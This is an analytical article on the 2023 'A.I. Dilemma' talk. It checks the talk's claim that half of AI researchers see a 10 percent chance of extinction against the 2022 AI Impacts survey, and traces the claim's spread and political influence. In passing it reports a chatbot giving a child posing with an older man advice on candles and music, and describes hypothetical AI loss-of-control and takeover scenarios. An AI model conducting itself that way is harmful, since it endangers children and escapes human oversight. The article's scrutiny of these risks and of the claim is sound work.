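# The 2023 "A.I. Dilemma" talk and its claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction

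## The talk and what it argued

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave "The A.I. Dilemma", a talk about the risks of artificial intelligence, to a private audience in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. Harris is a former design ethicist at Google. Raskin has worked since 2017 on the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication. They and Randima Fernando founded the Center for Humane Technology, a San Francisco nonprofit that became known for criticising social media. All three appear in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about how social media companies capture and steer people's attention.

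About five minutes into the recording, Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI at 10 percent or more. The number comes from a single question in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The question, which 162 people answered, covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Whether Harris described the survey fairly depends on the sample and the wording.

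### How the talk came about

Tristan Harris traces the talk to January 2023, a month or two after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he recalls calls from friends in the tech industry who had moved to AI labs. They told him that a large jump in capabilities was coming and that the arms race between the companies was out of control. He first asked why they needed him, when people had been working on AI safety and governance for a decade. He came to think the problem was that the policy papers from this work were not leading to action. In another interview on The Singju Post, he remembers the callers asking him to use his connections in Washington and "wake up the institutions".

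He and Raskin then interviewed what Harris now calls the top 100 people in AI, made slides from what they heard, and presented them on a tour. On stage in 2023 the two mentioned only "dozens and dozens and dozens" of phone calls, so Harris may be remembering the number imprecisely. The Center wrote at the time, on its podcast page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), that it had shown the slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, and it called the recorded talk the culmination of that work. Nancy Scola covered the Washington showing in The Information's *Scene and Heard* on 10 March, under a headline about an "alarming crash course in AI".

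The Center for Humane Technology's page for the San Francisco event, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), confirms the date and describes the audience as "leading technologists and decision-makers" with influence over the future of large language models. These models, which underlie products like ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, five days after the event, so everything the audience saw predates that release.

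The Center released the audio of the talk as a podcast episode on 24 March. Boing Boing recommended the talk on 31 March in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), warning that many moments in it are "alarmist–which I don't think is wrong". The video, which runs an hour and seven minutes, followed on 5 April, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Press & Media* page.

### The figure and the airplane

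The Singju Post has a full transcript with the speakers' names. Raskin began by granting the benefits of AI, and mentioned a Spanish tutor he had made with ChatGPT in about fifteen minutes. Harris then raised the talk's main question, whether companies were releasing large language models responsibly, and said people in the industry were telling him they were not. He compared his position to getting a call in 1944 from Robert Oppenheimer, inside a Manhattan Project nobody had heard of, asking for outside help.

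Harris justified the comparison with a statistic that he said had surprised him. Half of AI researchers, he told the audience, put the chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI" at 10 percent or more. When he repeated the figure for emphasis, he left out extinction, saying only that half of AI researchers saw a 10 percent or greater chance "from humans' inability to control AI". He then asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half of the engineers who make it told them there was a 10 percent chance that everybody goes down. Harris said that we are rapidly putting people on this plane because of dynamics that the rest of the talk would explain.

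Neither speaker named the survey aloud or told the audience who had asked the question and how many had answered. The Center for Humane Technology linked to the survey in the first citation under its YouTube video of the talk, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). It also listed the claim first among the "major takeaways" on its podcast page, in almost the same words Harris used, but gave no source beside it and didn't mention disempowerment. The sentence was still there in March 2026.

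For the YouTube release, the Center also added a short teaser to the beginning. *The Ai Dilemma*, a second transcript made from that version, includes the Oppenheimer call and the extinction figure in full before Wozniak speaks, so YouTube viewers heard the figure in the first minute.

### Three rules and two contacts

The argument starts from three rules of technology. The first is that whoever invents a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibility, which is seldom obvious beforehand. Nobody needed a legal right to be forgotten until computers could keep records of people forever, or a right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came on the market. The American jurist Louis Brandeis then had to invent the right to privacy more or less from scratch. The second rule is that a technology that confers power will start a race. The third is that the race ends in tragedy if the racers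 do not coordinate, since no player can stop it alone. The Center gave these rules their own episode in April, Your Undivided Attention's *Spotlight* (2023).

Harris and Raskin's evidence for the rules was social media, which they called humanity's "first contact" with AI. This simple AI only calculated which photo or video would keep a person scrolling, and its engineers were only trying to maximise engagement. But the speakers said it was enough to produce addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation, fake news and a breakdown of democracy. Harris said "humanity lost" because both the companies and their critics overlooked the underlying arms race for attention. He accepted that the benefits the companies had promised, giving everyone a voice and connecting friends, were real, and so were the addiction and disinformation that critics had pointed to. But by the time people saw the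 arms race, elections, journalism and teenagers' social lives all ran through the platforms, and regulation had become very hard. The speakers call this entanglement.

The "second contact" was with generative models, which create text, images and sound instead of selecting them. Raskin's mnemonic for the two contacts was curation AI and then creation AI. The speakers argued that the second followed the same pattern as the first, with true promises (faster writing and coding, help with climate change), familiar worries (bias, jobs) and a race going on behind both. The difference, they said, was that entanglement had not happened yet. Their case for urgency rests entirely on that difference and not on the extinction figure. Someone who gives the idea of extinction no credence could accept the case if they also accepted the speakers' history of social media, though that is a lot to accept.

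### "Gollem-class" AIs

The long middle section of the talk was about why the second contact should be worse than the first. Until about 2017, Raskin explained, computer vision, speech recognition and image generation were separate fields with separate textbooks, and an advance in one did little for the others. Then researchers introduced the transformer, a design that can treat almost anything as a language. Researchers cut an image, a sound or a brain scan into pieces and train the model to predict the missing piece or the next one. After that change, he said, work in each field contributed to progress in all of them.

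The speakers found no settled name for the resulting systems, so they called them "generative large language multi-modal models", or GLLMMs. They pronounced the acronym like "golem", the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life; the transcript spells it "Gollem". Harris liked the name because such models, like the golem, gain capacities that nobody built into them. He added that he was not claiming they had minds or goals of their own.

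The talk then moved quickly through demonstrations of AI reconstructing what people see from scans of their brains, locating people in a room from Wi-Fi signals alone, writing code on request to exploit a security hole, and cloning a voice from three seconds of audio. Raskin said that models could not do arithmetic at one size but could at a larger one, and that no one could predict when this would happen. Harris said ChatGPT's research-grade knowledge of chemistry was discovered only after it had shipped to 100 million people. Models had also begun to generate their own training data and speed up computer code. Raskin contrasted this with nuclear weapons, saying that "nukes don't make stronger nukes", but AI makes stronger AI. To show that even experts misjudge the pace, he cited forecasters who in 2021 had expected AI to need four years to reach 52 percent on a test of competition mathematics,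 when it took less than one.

### The race to deploy

Harris said one would want to release capabilities slowly when they are growing like this. He then listed a series of reassurances and rejected each one.

The speakers argued that companies were releasing AI to the public too quickly. Facebook had taken four and a half years to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half, while ChatGPT had taken two months, and Microsoft was already building it into the Windows 11 taskbar. The technology was also reaching children. Snapchat had just added a chatbot to its app, and when Raskin, posing as a 13-year-old, told it about a planned trip with a man 18 years older, it gave advice about candles and music. The speakers said there was about one safety researcher for every thirty people building the systems, and that most of the important research had moved from universities into the companies'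 labs.

The last reassurance was that at least the smartest people in AI safety believe it can be done safely. At this point, about fifty minutes into the recording, Harris repeated the extinction figure, this time in full, along with the plane analogy. He said the companies were in a for-profit race "to onboard humanity onto that plane from every angle".

He explained the mechanism more plainly to NBC's Lester Holt two weeks later. In *Video Link*, a transcript of part of that interview, he compares the launch of ChatGPT to "firing the starting gun", after which every other company concluded that it had to deploy too or lose to Microsoft. In this account, even a cautious company could not deploy that quickly and also get it right.

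### *The Day After* and the requests

Harris cited the nuclear age as a precedent for avoiding the dangers of AI. After 1945, countries signed test-ban treaties and created new international institutions, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though people could reasonably have expected either the end of the world or bombs in every country. He called the public release of AI models the equivalent of above-ground nuclear testing.

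Harris gave some of the credit to *The Day After*, a film broadcast on American television in 1983 that follows the residents of small Kansas towns through a nuclear war. He said that 100 million Americans watched it, and that a broadcast to the Soviet public in 1987 helped both sides see what they stood to lose. He was equally interested in the live discussion that followed the American broadcast, in which the journalist Ted Koppel questioned Henry Kissinger, Elie Wiesel, Carl Sagan and others. Raskin asked the audience to imagine a similar discussion about AI on national television, with the heads of the major labs and the leading safety experts. Harris said that otherwise five people at five companies would decide for everyone.

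The talk's requests were modest compared with its opening. Harris reported that the AI safety people he had consulted mainly wanted to selectively slow the *public deployment* of large language models, while research and AI development continued. He wanted regulators to treat the models like drugs and aircraft, as unsafe until the maker shows otherwise. Raskin relayed two further proposals from others. One was "know your customer", a rule borrowed from banking, under which a developer must check who is getting access to a model. The other was liability, under which a developer that releases a model, or lets it leak, pays for the damage, as a parent pays when a child breaks something in a supermarket. His example was a model that Facebook had released to researchers 13 days earlier and that was on the message board 4chan within days.

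They also addressed the objection that slowing down means losing to China. Harris replied that unregulated deployment would make the United States lose, because it would tear American society apart as social media had. He added that the Chinese government distrusted these models too much to release them to its own public, and that Chinese developers were drawing on openly released American ones. Beyond this, the two did not claim to have a plan. "We don't know what the answers are", Harris told the room. In the text under the YouTube video, the Center encouraged viewers to call their representatives and press for hearings on AI risk.

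### An extinction figure in a talk about something else

All this fits poorly with the way the talk began. Eight minutes after the plane analogy, Harris told the audience that the subject was not "the AGI apocalypse" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the whole range of what people can). Raskin explained the phrase as a scenario in which AI becomes smarter than humans across the board, starts to improve itself, and then grants somebody's wish in a way nobody intended. For example, someone asks to be the richest person, so the AI kills everyone else. Raskin called this a "significant and real concern" but set it aside, as Harris did again half an hour later.

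But human extinction from our inability to control AI is more or less that story. The speakers instead argued that AI would bring automated scams and blackmail, cyberweapons, personalized propaganda and a general collapse of trust in what people see and hear. These harms are serious, and the bioweapons they mentioned briefly near the end bring the list closer to catastrophe, but a survey answer about extinction isn't evidence for any of them.

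The best defence of the figure is that Harris used it to show how alarmed researchers were. He introduced it to support his report that insiders were worried, and the talk then cited the race between companies to explain why they kept deploying AI anyway. A survey can reasonably serve that purpose, but this one fits only loosely, because a researcher can see a 10 percent chance of disaster from a far more capable future system and have no strong view about a chatbot in Snapchat. The speakers also mixed the risks of current products with the risk of extinction. Raskin had set the AI apocalypse aside, but the claim that "AI makes stronger AI" is about self-improvement, a central part of that scenario, so a listener could reasonably have concluded that the talk was about extinction.

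### Why they wanted it visceral

The presenters chose the plane, the golem and the Oppenheimer call deliberately, and they explained why on stage. Raskin's reason was an experience in January 2022, when he tried to explain image generators to reporters. They nodded as he described software that makes pictures no one has seen before, then asked which database the pictures had come from. He compared their minds to a rubber band that stretches around a new idea and then snaps back, and said the same thing happened to him whenever he opened Twitter and saw a delightful new feature.

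Harris said that AI is abstract and gives people nothing they can physically sense, so he wanted to give them "a more visceral way of experiencing the exponential curves" ahead. He argued that life on the savannah had not prepared human beings to perceive such curves, so a chart alone would make little impression. For the same reason, he paused to ask the audience to take a breath and warned that friends at cocktail parties would soon be telling them they were crazy.

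He still believed in the method in 2026, when he returned to *The Day After* in a conversation with Sam Harris. He said the film had taught its viewers no new facts, because everyone already knew from photographs what an atomic bomb could do, but people had avoided facing the "visceral consequences". He recalled that Ronald Reagan wrote of being depressed for weeks after watching it.

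## The 2022 survey behind the figure

Harris's figure comes from the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran by email from 12 June to 3 August 2022. Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, ran it with Ben Weinstein-Raun. It repeated almost all of the questions from a 2016 survey, and AI Impacts ran it again in 2023 and 2024. Most of the survey is about timing, such as when AI would be able to fold laundry, win the World Series of Poker or write a bestselling novel, and only a small part concerns extinction.

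All the respondents answered before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so they can't have been reacting to the race to deploy chatbots that the talk describes. Harris used opinions that other people gave in the summer of 2022 to support what insiders told him in early 2023.

### Whom AI Impacts invited

The survey went to people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team randomly divided all of that year's authors between its own survey and one that other researchers were running. It then emailed everyone in its half whose address it could find, about 4,271 people. Grace (2023) explains in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that the team usually offered them money, which had reached $50 by the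 final round, and described the topic only in broad terms.

An author here means anyone named on an accepted paper, from doctoral students to heads of labs. Near the end of the survey, AI Impacts also asked "Are you an AI researcher?", presumably because having a paper at one of these conferences doesn't necessarily make someone an AI researcher.

Of the 4,271 people invited, 738 answered at least part of the survey, a response rate of 17 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), a journal article that covers both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that only 536 of the 738 reached the end.

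### Why only 162 people answered the question

The full questionnaire runs to 42 printed pages, partly because it contains several versions of many questions. AI Impacts told participants that it would take around 15 minutes, which was too short to answer everything, so each participant received a random selection of the questions, except for those who had taken part in earlier surveys. They got the questions they had seen before, so that AI Impacts could track whether their opinions had changed.

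Two questions near the end of the questionnaire were directly about extinction. AI Impacts gave them only to a random subset of respondents, each of whom saw just one. Of the 738 respondents, 162 answered the control question, which was about extinction or similar disempowerment from "human inability to control" AI, and 149 answered the general extinction question, which does not mention control. The other 427 answered neither, some because they had dropped out by then and the rest because they had not received either question.

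After giving completion figures for both years, Grace and colleagues report that over 90 percent of the people who saw any given question answered it. If that holds for the control question in 2022, at most 180 people saw it, and at least 558 of the 738 respondents, or about three quarters, never had the chance to answer it.

The 162 answers amount to 22 percent of the people who took the survey and 4 percent of those AI Impacts invited. Mathias Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), a fact-check for the news site Warp News, calls the 4 percent a response rate, but this counts people who were given a different question as if they had refused to answer. The relevant response rate is roughly 17 percent, less any loss from people who quit partway. That is low enough for non-response to be a real concern, but the concern applies to the whole survey rather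 than to this question in particular.

Grace makes a similar argument in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), which is mostly about the 2023 survey. She writes that because chance decides who receives a question, the people who answer it are an unbiased sample of everyone who took the survey. Asking only some respondents does make the result less precise. When half of 162 randomly chosen people give a certain answer, the usual margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. So if AI Impacts had put the control question to all of its respondents, the share answering 10 percent or more could plausibly have been from 42 to 58 percent.

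AI Impacts is partly to blame for the confusion. Its results page listed 738 total replies and noted that only a subset of respondents had received the extinction questions, but it didn't give the number of answers to either question. A reader had to download the anonymised data to learn that the presenters' figure came from 162 people. Grace concedes in the FAQ that the group's blog post about the 2022 survey was "terse", and that thin descriptions of the method may have contributed to misunderstandings.

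### The three questions

Besides the two extinction questions, AI Impacts asked all participants a broader one, the outcomes question. Respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The form gave "human extinction" as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

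The machines in this question are far more capable than anything Harris and Raskin demonstrated. When AI Impacts combined the respondents' forecasts, the result was a 50 percent chance that such machines would exist by 2059.

The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5 percent, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 14 percent. Grace found that 9 percent of respondents put the chance at 50 percent or more, compared with 3 percent in 2016. Those respondents account for at least 4.5 of the 14 points in the mean. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, while 25 percent gave it no chance. Some of those zeros may not have been deliberate, because every box on the form appears to have started at 0, and anyone who left the last box unchanged would have counted as a zero.

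Respondents leaned towards optimism overall, giving the two good outcomes a combined 50 percent chance on average and the two bad ones 31 percent. By Sundin's count, 110 of the 559 people who answered gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50 percent chance, while 50 gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance.

The outcomes question dates from 2016. Grace (2022) explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that she added the two extinction questions because she had come to think "extremely bad" was ambiguous and could include disasters well short of extinction. Both questions refer to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause is "future AI advances" in the general extinction question and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the control question.

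Respondents answered both questions by typing a percentage into an empty box. Neither question set a deadline, so an answer could refer to the next twenty years or the next thousand. AI Impacts also didn't define "disempowerment", which usually means that humanity permanently loses control of its future while people remain alive.

| Question | Answers | Median | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
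| Outcomes question (chance of "extremely bad") | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| General extinction question | 149 | 5% | under 50% |
| Control question | 162 | 10% | 50% |

The median answer to the control question was twice the median for the general question. It should not have been higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. No individual was inconsistent, because nobody saw both questions. AI Impacts suggests that the difference could be due to chance or to people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a vague one. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, since the control question again had the higher median in 2023, with 661 answers.

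### What a median of 10 percent means

A median of 10 percent always means that at least half of the respondents answered 10 percent or more. The median is the midpoint of the answers when they are put in order. With 162 answers, it falls between the 81st and the 82nd, counting from the lowest. The 82nd answer must therefore be at least 10 percent, and so must the 80 answers above it, which makes 81 people, or half of 162.

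Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who checked the claim, counted 81 people who answered 10 percent or higher, according to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, and Sundin gives the same number. That is exactly half of those who answered the question, so Harris's "half" is correct, but if one of those people had answered 5 percent instead of 10, the share would have been just under half. The published median also depends slightly on how it is calculated. The 81st-lowest answer must have been below 10 percent, so averaging the two middle answers, as statisticians often do, could produce a lower figure.

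The other 81 people put the chance below 10 percent. Saying that half of the respondents think the chance is less than 10 percent would be just as accurate, but it would sound far more reassuring.

A person who answers 10 percent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that extinction won't happen, so neither version means that half of the respondents expect it. All 81 people in the upper half could have answered exactly 10 percent without any of them expecting a catastrophe. On 8 March 2023, the day before the talk, Grace warned about a related mistake. She explained that a median of 5 percent describes the opinion of the researcher in the middle, not the share of researchers who expect an extremely bad outcome. The researchers who expect one are those who put its chance above 50 percent. For the outcomes question, that is at most the 9 percent who answered 50 percent or more.

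A median can also make two sets of opinions look further apart than they are. People tend to estimate probabilities in round numbers, so many answers are 5 or 10 percent and few are in between. On the outcomes question, 52 percent of respondents answered below 10 percent and 48 percent answered 10 percent or more. If about a dozen of the 559 had moved from 5 percent to 10, the median would have doubled, even though the group's opinions would hardly have changed. Grace offered this as a possible reason for the gap between the two extinction questions, noting that the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. In samples this small, the difference between "half say at least 5 percent" and "half say at least 10 percent" is weak evidence that opinions differ.

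### The talk's sentence against the source

Each phrase in Harris's claim corresponds to something in the survey, though not always exactly.

| Harris's words | What is in the survey | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "50%" | 81 of the 162 people who answered the control question | Matches |
| "AI researchers" | Authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 who received the question and answered it | Widened |
| "10% or greater chance" | Answers of 10 percent or more, with no deadline | Matches |
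| "humans go extinct" | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Disempowerment dropped |
| "our inability to control AI" | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Matches, but "future advanced" dropped |

Harris got the numbers right. He also read the median correctly, and his sentence does not claim that half of researchers expect extinction.

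He went further than the source by saying "AI researchers". AI Impacts drew its names from two conferences in a single year, so even with a perfect response rate the survey could only have described the authors at those conferences. Extending the result to AI researchers in general requires assuming that other researchers think alike, and the talk did not mention this assumption. Techdirt objects instead that the claim turns 81 people into half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members. But every poll generalises from a few people to many, and 162 people would be enough for a rough estimate if they were a random sample of the field.

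The change from "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "go extinct" is more serious. Suppose a respondent thought there was a 10 percent chance that AI systems would permanently take control and leave people alive but powerless, and no chance that they would kill everyone. That person would answer 10 percent, and Harris's sentence would count them among those who see a 10 percent chance of extinction. Nobody can tell from the answers how many respondents held such a view, because AI Impacts asked for a single number covering both outcomes. AI Impacts had published the full wording on its results page on 3 August 2022, seven months before the talk, so the presenters can't blame the page for the omission.

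Harris described the cause of the catastrophe more faithfully. The words "inability to control" come almost directly from the survey and identify the question he had in mind. That question also had the more alarming result. If he had used the general extinction question, he could only have said that half of the researchers saw a chance of 5 percent or more. Sundin criticises him and others for choosing the higher number. Harris had some reason to prefer the question about control, since the talk was about companies losing control of what they build, but if he knew of both results, he should have mentioned both.

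Because the talk left out the words "future advanced" and was largely about existing products, listeners could easily have taken the 10 percent as a judgement on those products. The written version on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast page leaves out the same words. It also says that humans will go extinct from "their inability to control AI", which is slightly ambiguous because "their" could refer to the researchers.

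A different version of the claim reached television viewers two weeks after the talk. In the NBC interview that *Video Link* transcribes, Lester Holt said Raskin had pointed to a survey in which nearly half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This fits the outcomes question, where the figure was 48 percent, rather than the control question. Holt's version is better because more than three times as many people answered the outcomes question as the control question, and because he presented extinction as one example of a bad outcome. He did not mention that respondents had to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. Raskin then returned to the airplane comparison and to "50% of the engineers".

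If Harris mainly wanted to show that researchers were worried, other answers in the same survey would have been better evidence. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the present, and 69 percent of respondents chose "more" or "much more", up from 49 percent in 2016. Respondents didn't have to estimate probabilities or guess about the distant future, and 263 people answered, about a hundred more than answered the control question. The result also supports the speakers' call for more caution.

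Other results would have complicated his account. AI Impacts showed some respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI will pursue the goal people give it even where that goal differs from what they really want. Of those respondents, 58 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 27 percent thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 40 percent thought it less valuable. AI Impacts also asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 59 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

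## How the talk and the figure spread

Harris and Raskin presented the extinction figure in person to invited audiences before it reached the public through NBC's evening news, The New York Times and the Center's own podcast. All of this happened before the Center put the San Francisco talk on YouTube on 5 April 2023.

### The audience

The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, a hostile article from later in 2023, reported that more than a hundred leaders in media, government, philanthropy and business attended the talk in New York. At least two veteran technology journalists were also there and were unconvinced. Steven Levy wrote about the event that March in a Wired article titled "How to Start an AI Panic". Kara Swisher interviewed Harris afterwards, and when she objected that the extinction figure came from a single question with "around 150 responses", in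 a survey that had not been peer reviewed, he replied, "Don't trust one survey."

The critics may have looked up the wrong question. Harris was citing the control question, which had 162 answers, while the general extinction question had 149. The Daily Beast says that 3 percent of the people contacted and 20 percent of the respondents answered, which fits 149 answers but not 162, which would give 4 and 22 percent. Swisher's point about the small number holds either way. But the median answer to the general question was 5 percent, so anyone who looked it up would have seen that it didn't support Harris's claim.

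The Daily Beast also gets the order of events wrong, placing the presentation a month after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. In that letter, the institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter came out in late March, but the Center for Humane Technology was already describing the New York presentation in the past tense on 24 March.

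The video brought the talk to a much larger public. A copy of the Center for Humane Technology's YouTube page shows 3,390,320 views, and elsewhere the Center gives a figure of 3.6 million. The Center calls the talk one of the most watched presentations on AI risks, which is plausible, but it offers no comparison. The presenters' previous project, *The Social Dilemma*, had a far larger audience. Introducing them, Wozniak said it had reached 100 million people in 190 countries, according to the transcript on The Singju Post.

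View counts are a rough guide to how many people watched. Some viewers leave after a minute, others watch twice, and one commenter under the video described showing it to middle school classes. But even a short viewing was enough to come across the extinction figure, because the Center had put it in the opening teaser.

The presenters kept giving and discussing the talk through the summer. They took it to the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2023, and in the Politico podcast episode *How to confront the 'AI dilemma'* they urged Washington to move faster. Harris also reached conservative audiences. In May he told the commentator Glenn Beck that consumer chatbots were like "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. In August he appeared on Hugh Hewitt's radio show. Hewitt called him "extremely persuasive" in *Technologist Tristan Harris On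 "The Social Dilemma"* (2023) and predicted that he and Raskin would scare many people.

In 2026 the Center's founders appeared in a feature documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Its director, Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asked AI executives, researchers and critics what sort of world his child would inherit. The film opened in cinemas on 27 March, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, and reached Netflix and other large platforms by mid-September. The organisation announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see the film, a figure that describes access rather than viewership.

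Harris's argument had changed little by then. In an October interview, Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said the race would change once people were more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to one another. This is close to the talk's third rule, that a race ends in tragedy unless the racers coordinate, with fear as their reason to coordinate.

### Claims of political influence

The Center for Humane Technology says on its page about the talk that the presentation informed policy discussions "at the highest levels, including briefings to governors and their offices". It also credits the talk with bringing ideas such as "the AI race" into mainstream conversation and with galvanising safety teams inside technology companies. The page doesn't name any governor, law or company.

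The briefings are easy to believe, since the presenters were well connected and were touring with their slides. The claim about "the AI race" is weaker. Harris says friends in the labs were already describing an arms race to him in January 2023, before the talk existed. The Future of Life Institute also complained in its letter of an "out-of-control race" among the labs. Harris signed it, but so did nearly 3,000 other people within days, and the talk's contribution would be hard to separate from theirs.

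The spring of 2023 was also an unusually busy time for AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the open letter followed two weeks later, and ChatGPT was still new to most people. The Center had asked viewers to press their representatives for hearings, and in May a Senate subcommittee held one with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a witness. But senators had plenty of other reasons to question him that month.

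### Senator Murphy and the chemistry post

The clearest trace of the talk in Congress is a post by Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. On the night of Sunday 26 March, he told his million or so Twitter followers that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry without anyone programming it to. "It decided to teach itself, then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked," he wrote, according to Gizmodo's copy of the post, which ended, "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

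Murphy named no source, but the talk is a likely one. Harris had told the San Francisco audience that ChatGPT's research-grade knowledge of chemistry came to light only after 100 million people had the product. Murphy repeated the main points, that the chemistry was advanced, that nobody had built it in, and that the public already had access to it. The supporting reference listed under the Center's video is a specialist chemistry preprint, which a senator is unlikely to have found on his own. He could have heard the claim in Washington, where the presenters had shown their slides by 10 March, or on the podcast of the talk, which the Center released two days before his post. He can't have got it from the YouTube video, which came out ten days after his post.

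Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House on AI policy, told VentureBeat at the time that somebody was running an organised campaign of fear-mongering aimed at people in power, though he said he didn't know who. He mentioned "a show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco with deep fakes", which sounds very much like Harris and Raskin's presentation, and op-eds in The New York Times "by people who should know better". His account supports the idea that officials were seeing such presentations, but it doesn't establish that Murphy saw this one.

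Melanie Mitchell, who later checked the extinction figure, was among the researchers who objected to the post. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (Mitchell, 2023), she recalls telling Murphy that every sentence of his description was incorrect, and being astonished when the reply became her most liked post ever. Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand, and accused the experts of trying to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology". Mitchell found this strange, because she and many of his other critics wanted the same transparency and accountability from technology companies that he did. If the talk was Murphy's source, it alarmed a senator but also drew him into a public quarrel with potential allies.

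The extinction figure played no visible part in any of this. Murphy wrote that he was not talking about "AI going rogue and destroying humanity". He seems to have drawn instead on the talk's material about unexpected abilities and hasty releases. The haste still worried him two years later. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, quoted an essay in which Murphy accused AI companies of racing to deploy "job-killing AGI" before their competitors. By 2025, though, many people talked about AI this way, so his language is no longer good evidence of where he learned it.

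### Newsom's order

The case for influence on California's governor, Gavin Newsom, rests largely on one phrase. On 6 September 2023, Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23, on generative AI. In an interview about the order, he said that generative AI "is a new technology and requires a new class of responsibility" (The Japan Times, 2023). The talk's first rule is that when we invent a new technology, we uncover a new class of responsibility. The phrase is distinctive enough that coincidence seems unlikely, and Newsom or someone who prepared him had probably heard it from the Center or from someone repeating the Center.

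This is better evidence than the Center's own mention of briefings to governors, because it comes from Newsom and concerns a particular decision. It still doesn't show that the talk led him to sign the order or changed its contents, since politicians often borrow a good line to support something they already plan to do.

The order's contents suggest that any influence was limited. The announcement, Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (2023), describes a "measured approach" meant to protect people from harm while keeping California the world's AI leader. According to the summary in State of California's *Executive order* (2023), the order provides for a study of AI's development, use and risks, and for a process for the state government to evaluate and deploy it. State employees may also experiment with AI tools.

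Harris and Raskin had wanted limits on how companies release their models. Newsom's order applied to state agencies and did not restrict what companies could release. Someone persuaded by the whole talk would probably have wanted more, although a governor's power to act by executive order is limited.

The Center for Humane Technology's *In the Press* lists Politico and Bloomberg articles about the order among its coverage, so the organisation evidently saw a connection to its work. Newsom also interviewed both presenters on his podcast when *The AI Doc* was new. They talk for almost two hours in the episode, *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Controlled?*, including about eleven minutes on what California should do. The interview shows that the governor listens to them now, but it is little evidence of why he signed an order in 2023.

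### Meetings in Washington and with Biden

Harris met national leaders in the months after the talk. On 20 June 2023, he was among a group of AI experts and advocates who met President Biden in San Francisco. In September, he joined Bill Gates, Elon Musk and other technology leaders in a closed Senate meeting on AI. Within two days he was on television, repeating the talk's third rule almost word for word. He warned that the AI race would "end in tragedy" if Washington did not act, according to the Fox Business headline on the Center for Humane Technology's press list.

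These invitations show that politicians thought Harris was worth hearing on AI. It is harder to judge how much the talk contributed to this. Harris had been a prominent critic of technology companies for years, and Wozniak's introduction in March already described the two presenters as advisers to heads of state. The talk probably helped Harris become known for his views on AI, since most people had previously known him for his views on social media. No one has traced a documented result of either meeting to the talk.

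### How the wording changed

The figure spread more widely than the talk, and each person who repeated it worded it differently. The table shows the main versions from 2023 and how much each differed from the survey.

| Speaker or outlet | Date | Wording | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, in the talk | 9 March | "50% of AI researchers"; "10% or greater chance"; "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI" | Drops disempowerment |
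| Lester Holt, NBC | Late March | "nearly half"; "at least a 10% chance"; "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction" | Sound, if read as the outcomes question |
| The Center's podcast page | 24 March | "Half of AI researchers"; "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI" | Drops disempowerment |
| Harris, Raskin and Yuval Noah Harari, The New York Times | 24 March | "Half of those surveyed"; 10 percent or more; extinction or similar disempowerment | Keeps disempowerment, drops control, inflates the sample |
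| BroBible, headline | April | "Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct" | Drops the 10 percent, control and disempowerment |
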